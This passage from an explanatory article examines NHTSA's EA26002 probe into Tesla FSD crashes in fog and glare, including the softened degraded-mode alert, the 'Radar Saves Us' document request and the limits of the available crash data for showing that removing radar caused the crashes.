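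Changing the warnings also makes takeover counts harder to interpret. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA has asked why. Drivers may notice the quieter alert less often, so takeovers in fog could have fallen after the change even if the cameras worked no better.

The regulator's July 2026 letter contains 24 requests. One concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) connects directly to the decision to drop radar. The regulator also asks how Tesla defines "regressions", a term the company often uses about system performance, and how many examples of fog, glare and dust its datasets contained.

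EA26002 was still open on 6 August 2026, when NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of the requests to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). These include the ones about "Radar Saves Us", false braking, and validation before and after the 2021 change. An engineering analysis often precedes a recall, but NHTSA can also close the analysis without one.

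### Whether removing radar caused the crashes

Investigators have not established that removing radar caused the crashes. NHTSA defines the alleged defect as a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, and a camera-only car that was better at detecting poor visibility might have avoided some of the crashes. To show that radar would have helped, investigators would need to know whether it would have detected each hazard in time and whether the software would have responded. Tesla's older software might have ignored a stationary object on radar to avoid braking unnecessarily.

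The internal document's title doesn't settle the question either. The document's contents aren't public, and its title could be ironic or refer to one narrow technical scenario, as Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* cautions.

The investigation also hasn't shown that training on takeovers was to blame. NHTSA believes the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene. That closely fits the selection problem, but Tesla also trains on other data, and the public documents don't show how much of its fog and glare data came from takeovers.

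More crash data may not resolve the question of radar. NHTSA asked for Tesla's monthly mileage by driving mode and model since July 2024, three years after the change began. It didn't ask for a breakdown by weather, so the figures can't be used to calculate a crash rate in fog, with or without radar. Tests that Tesla ran before and after the 2021 change could be more informative if they covered poor visibility, but the public may never see them. In 2025, Tesla requested confidentiality for one entire response in the earlier investigation, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that no public version is available.
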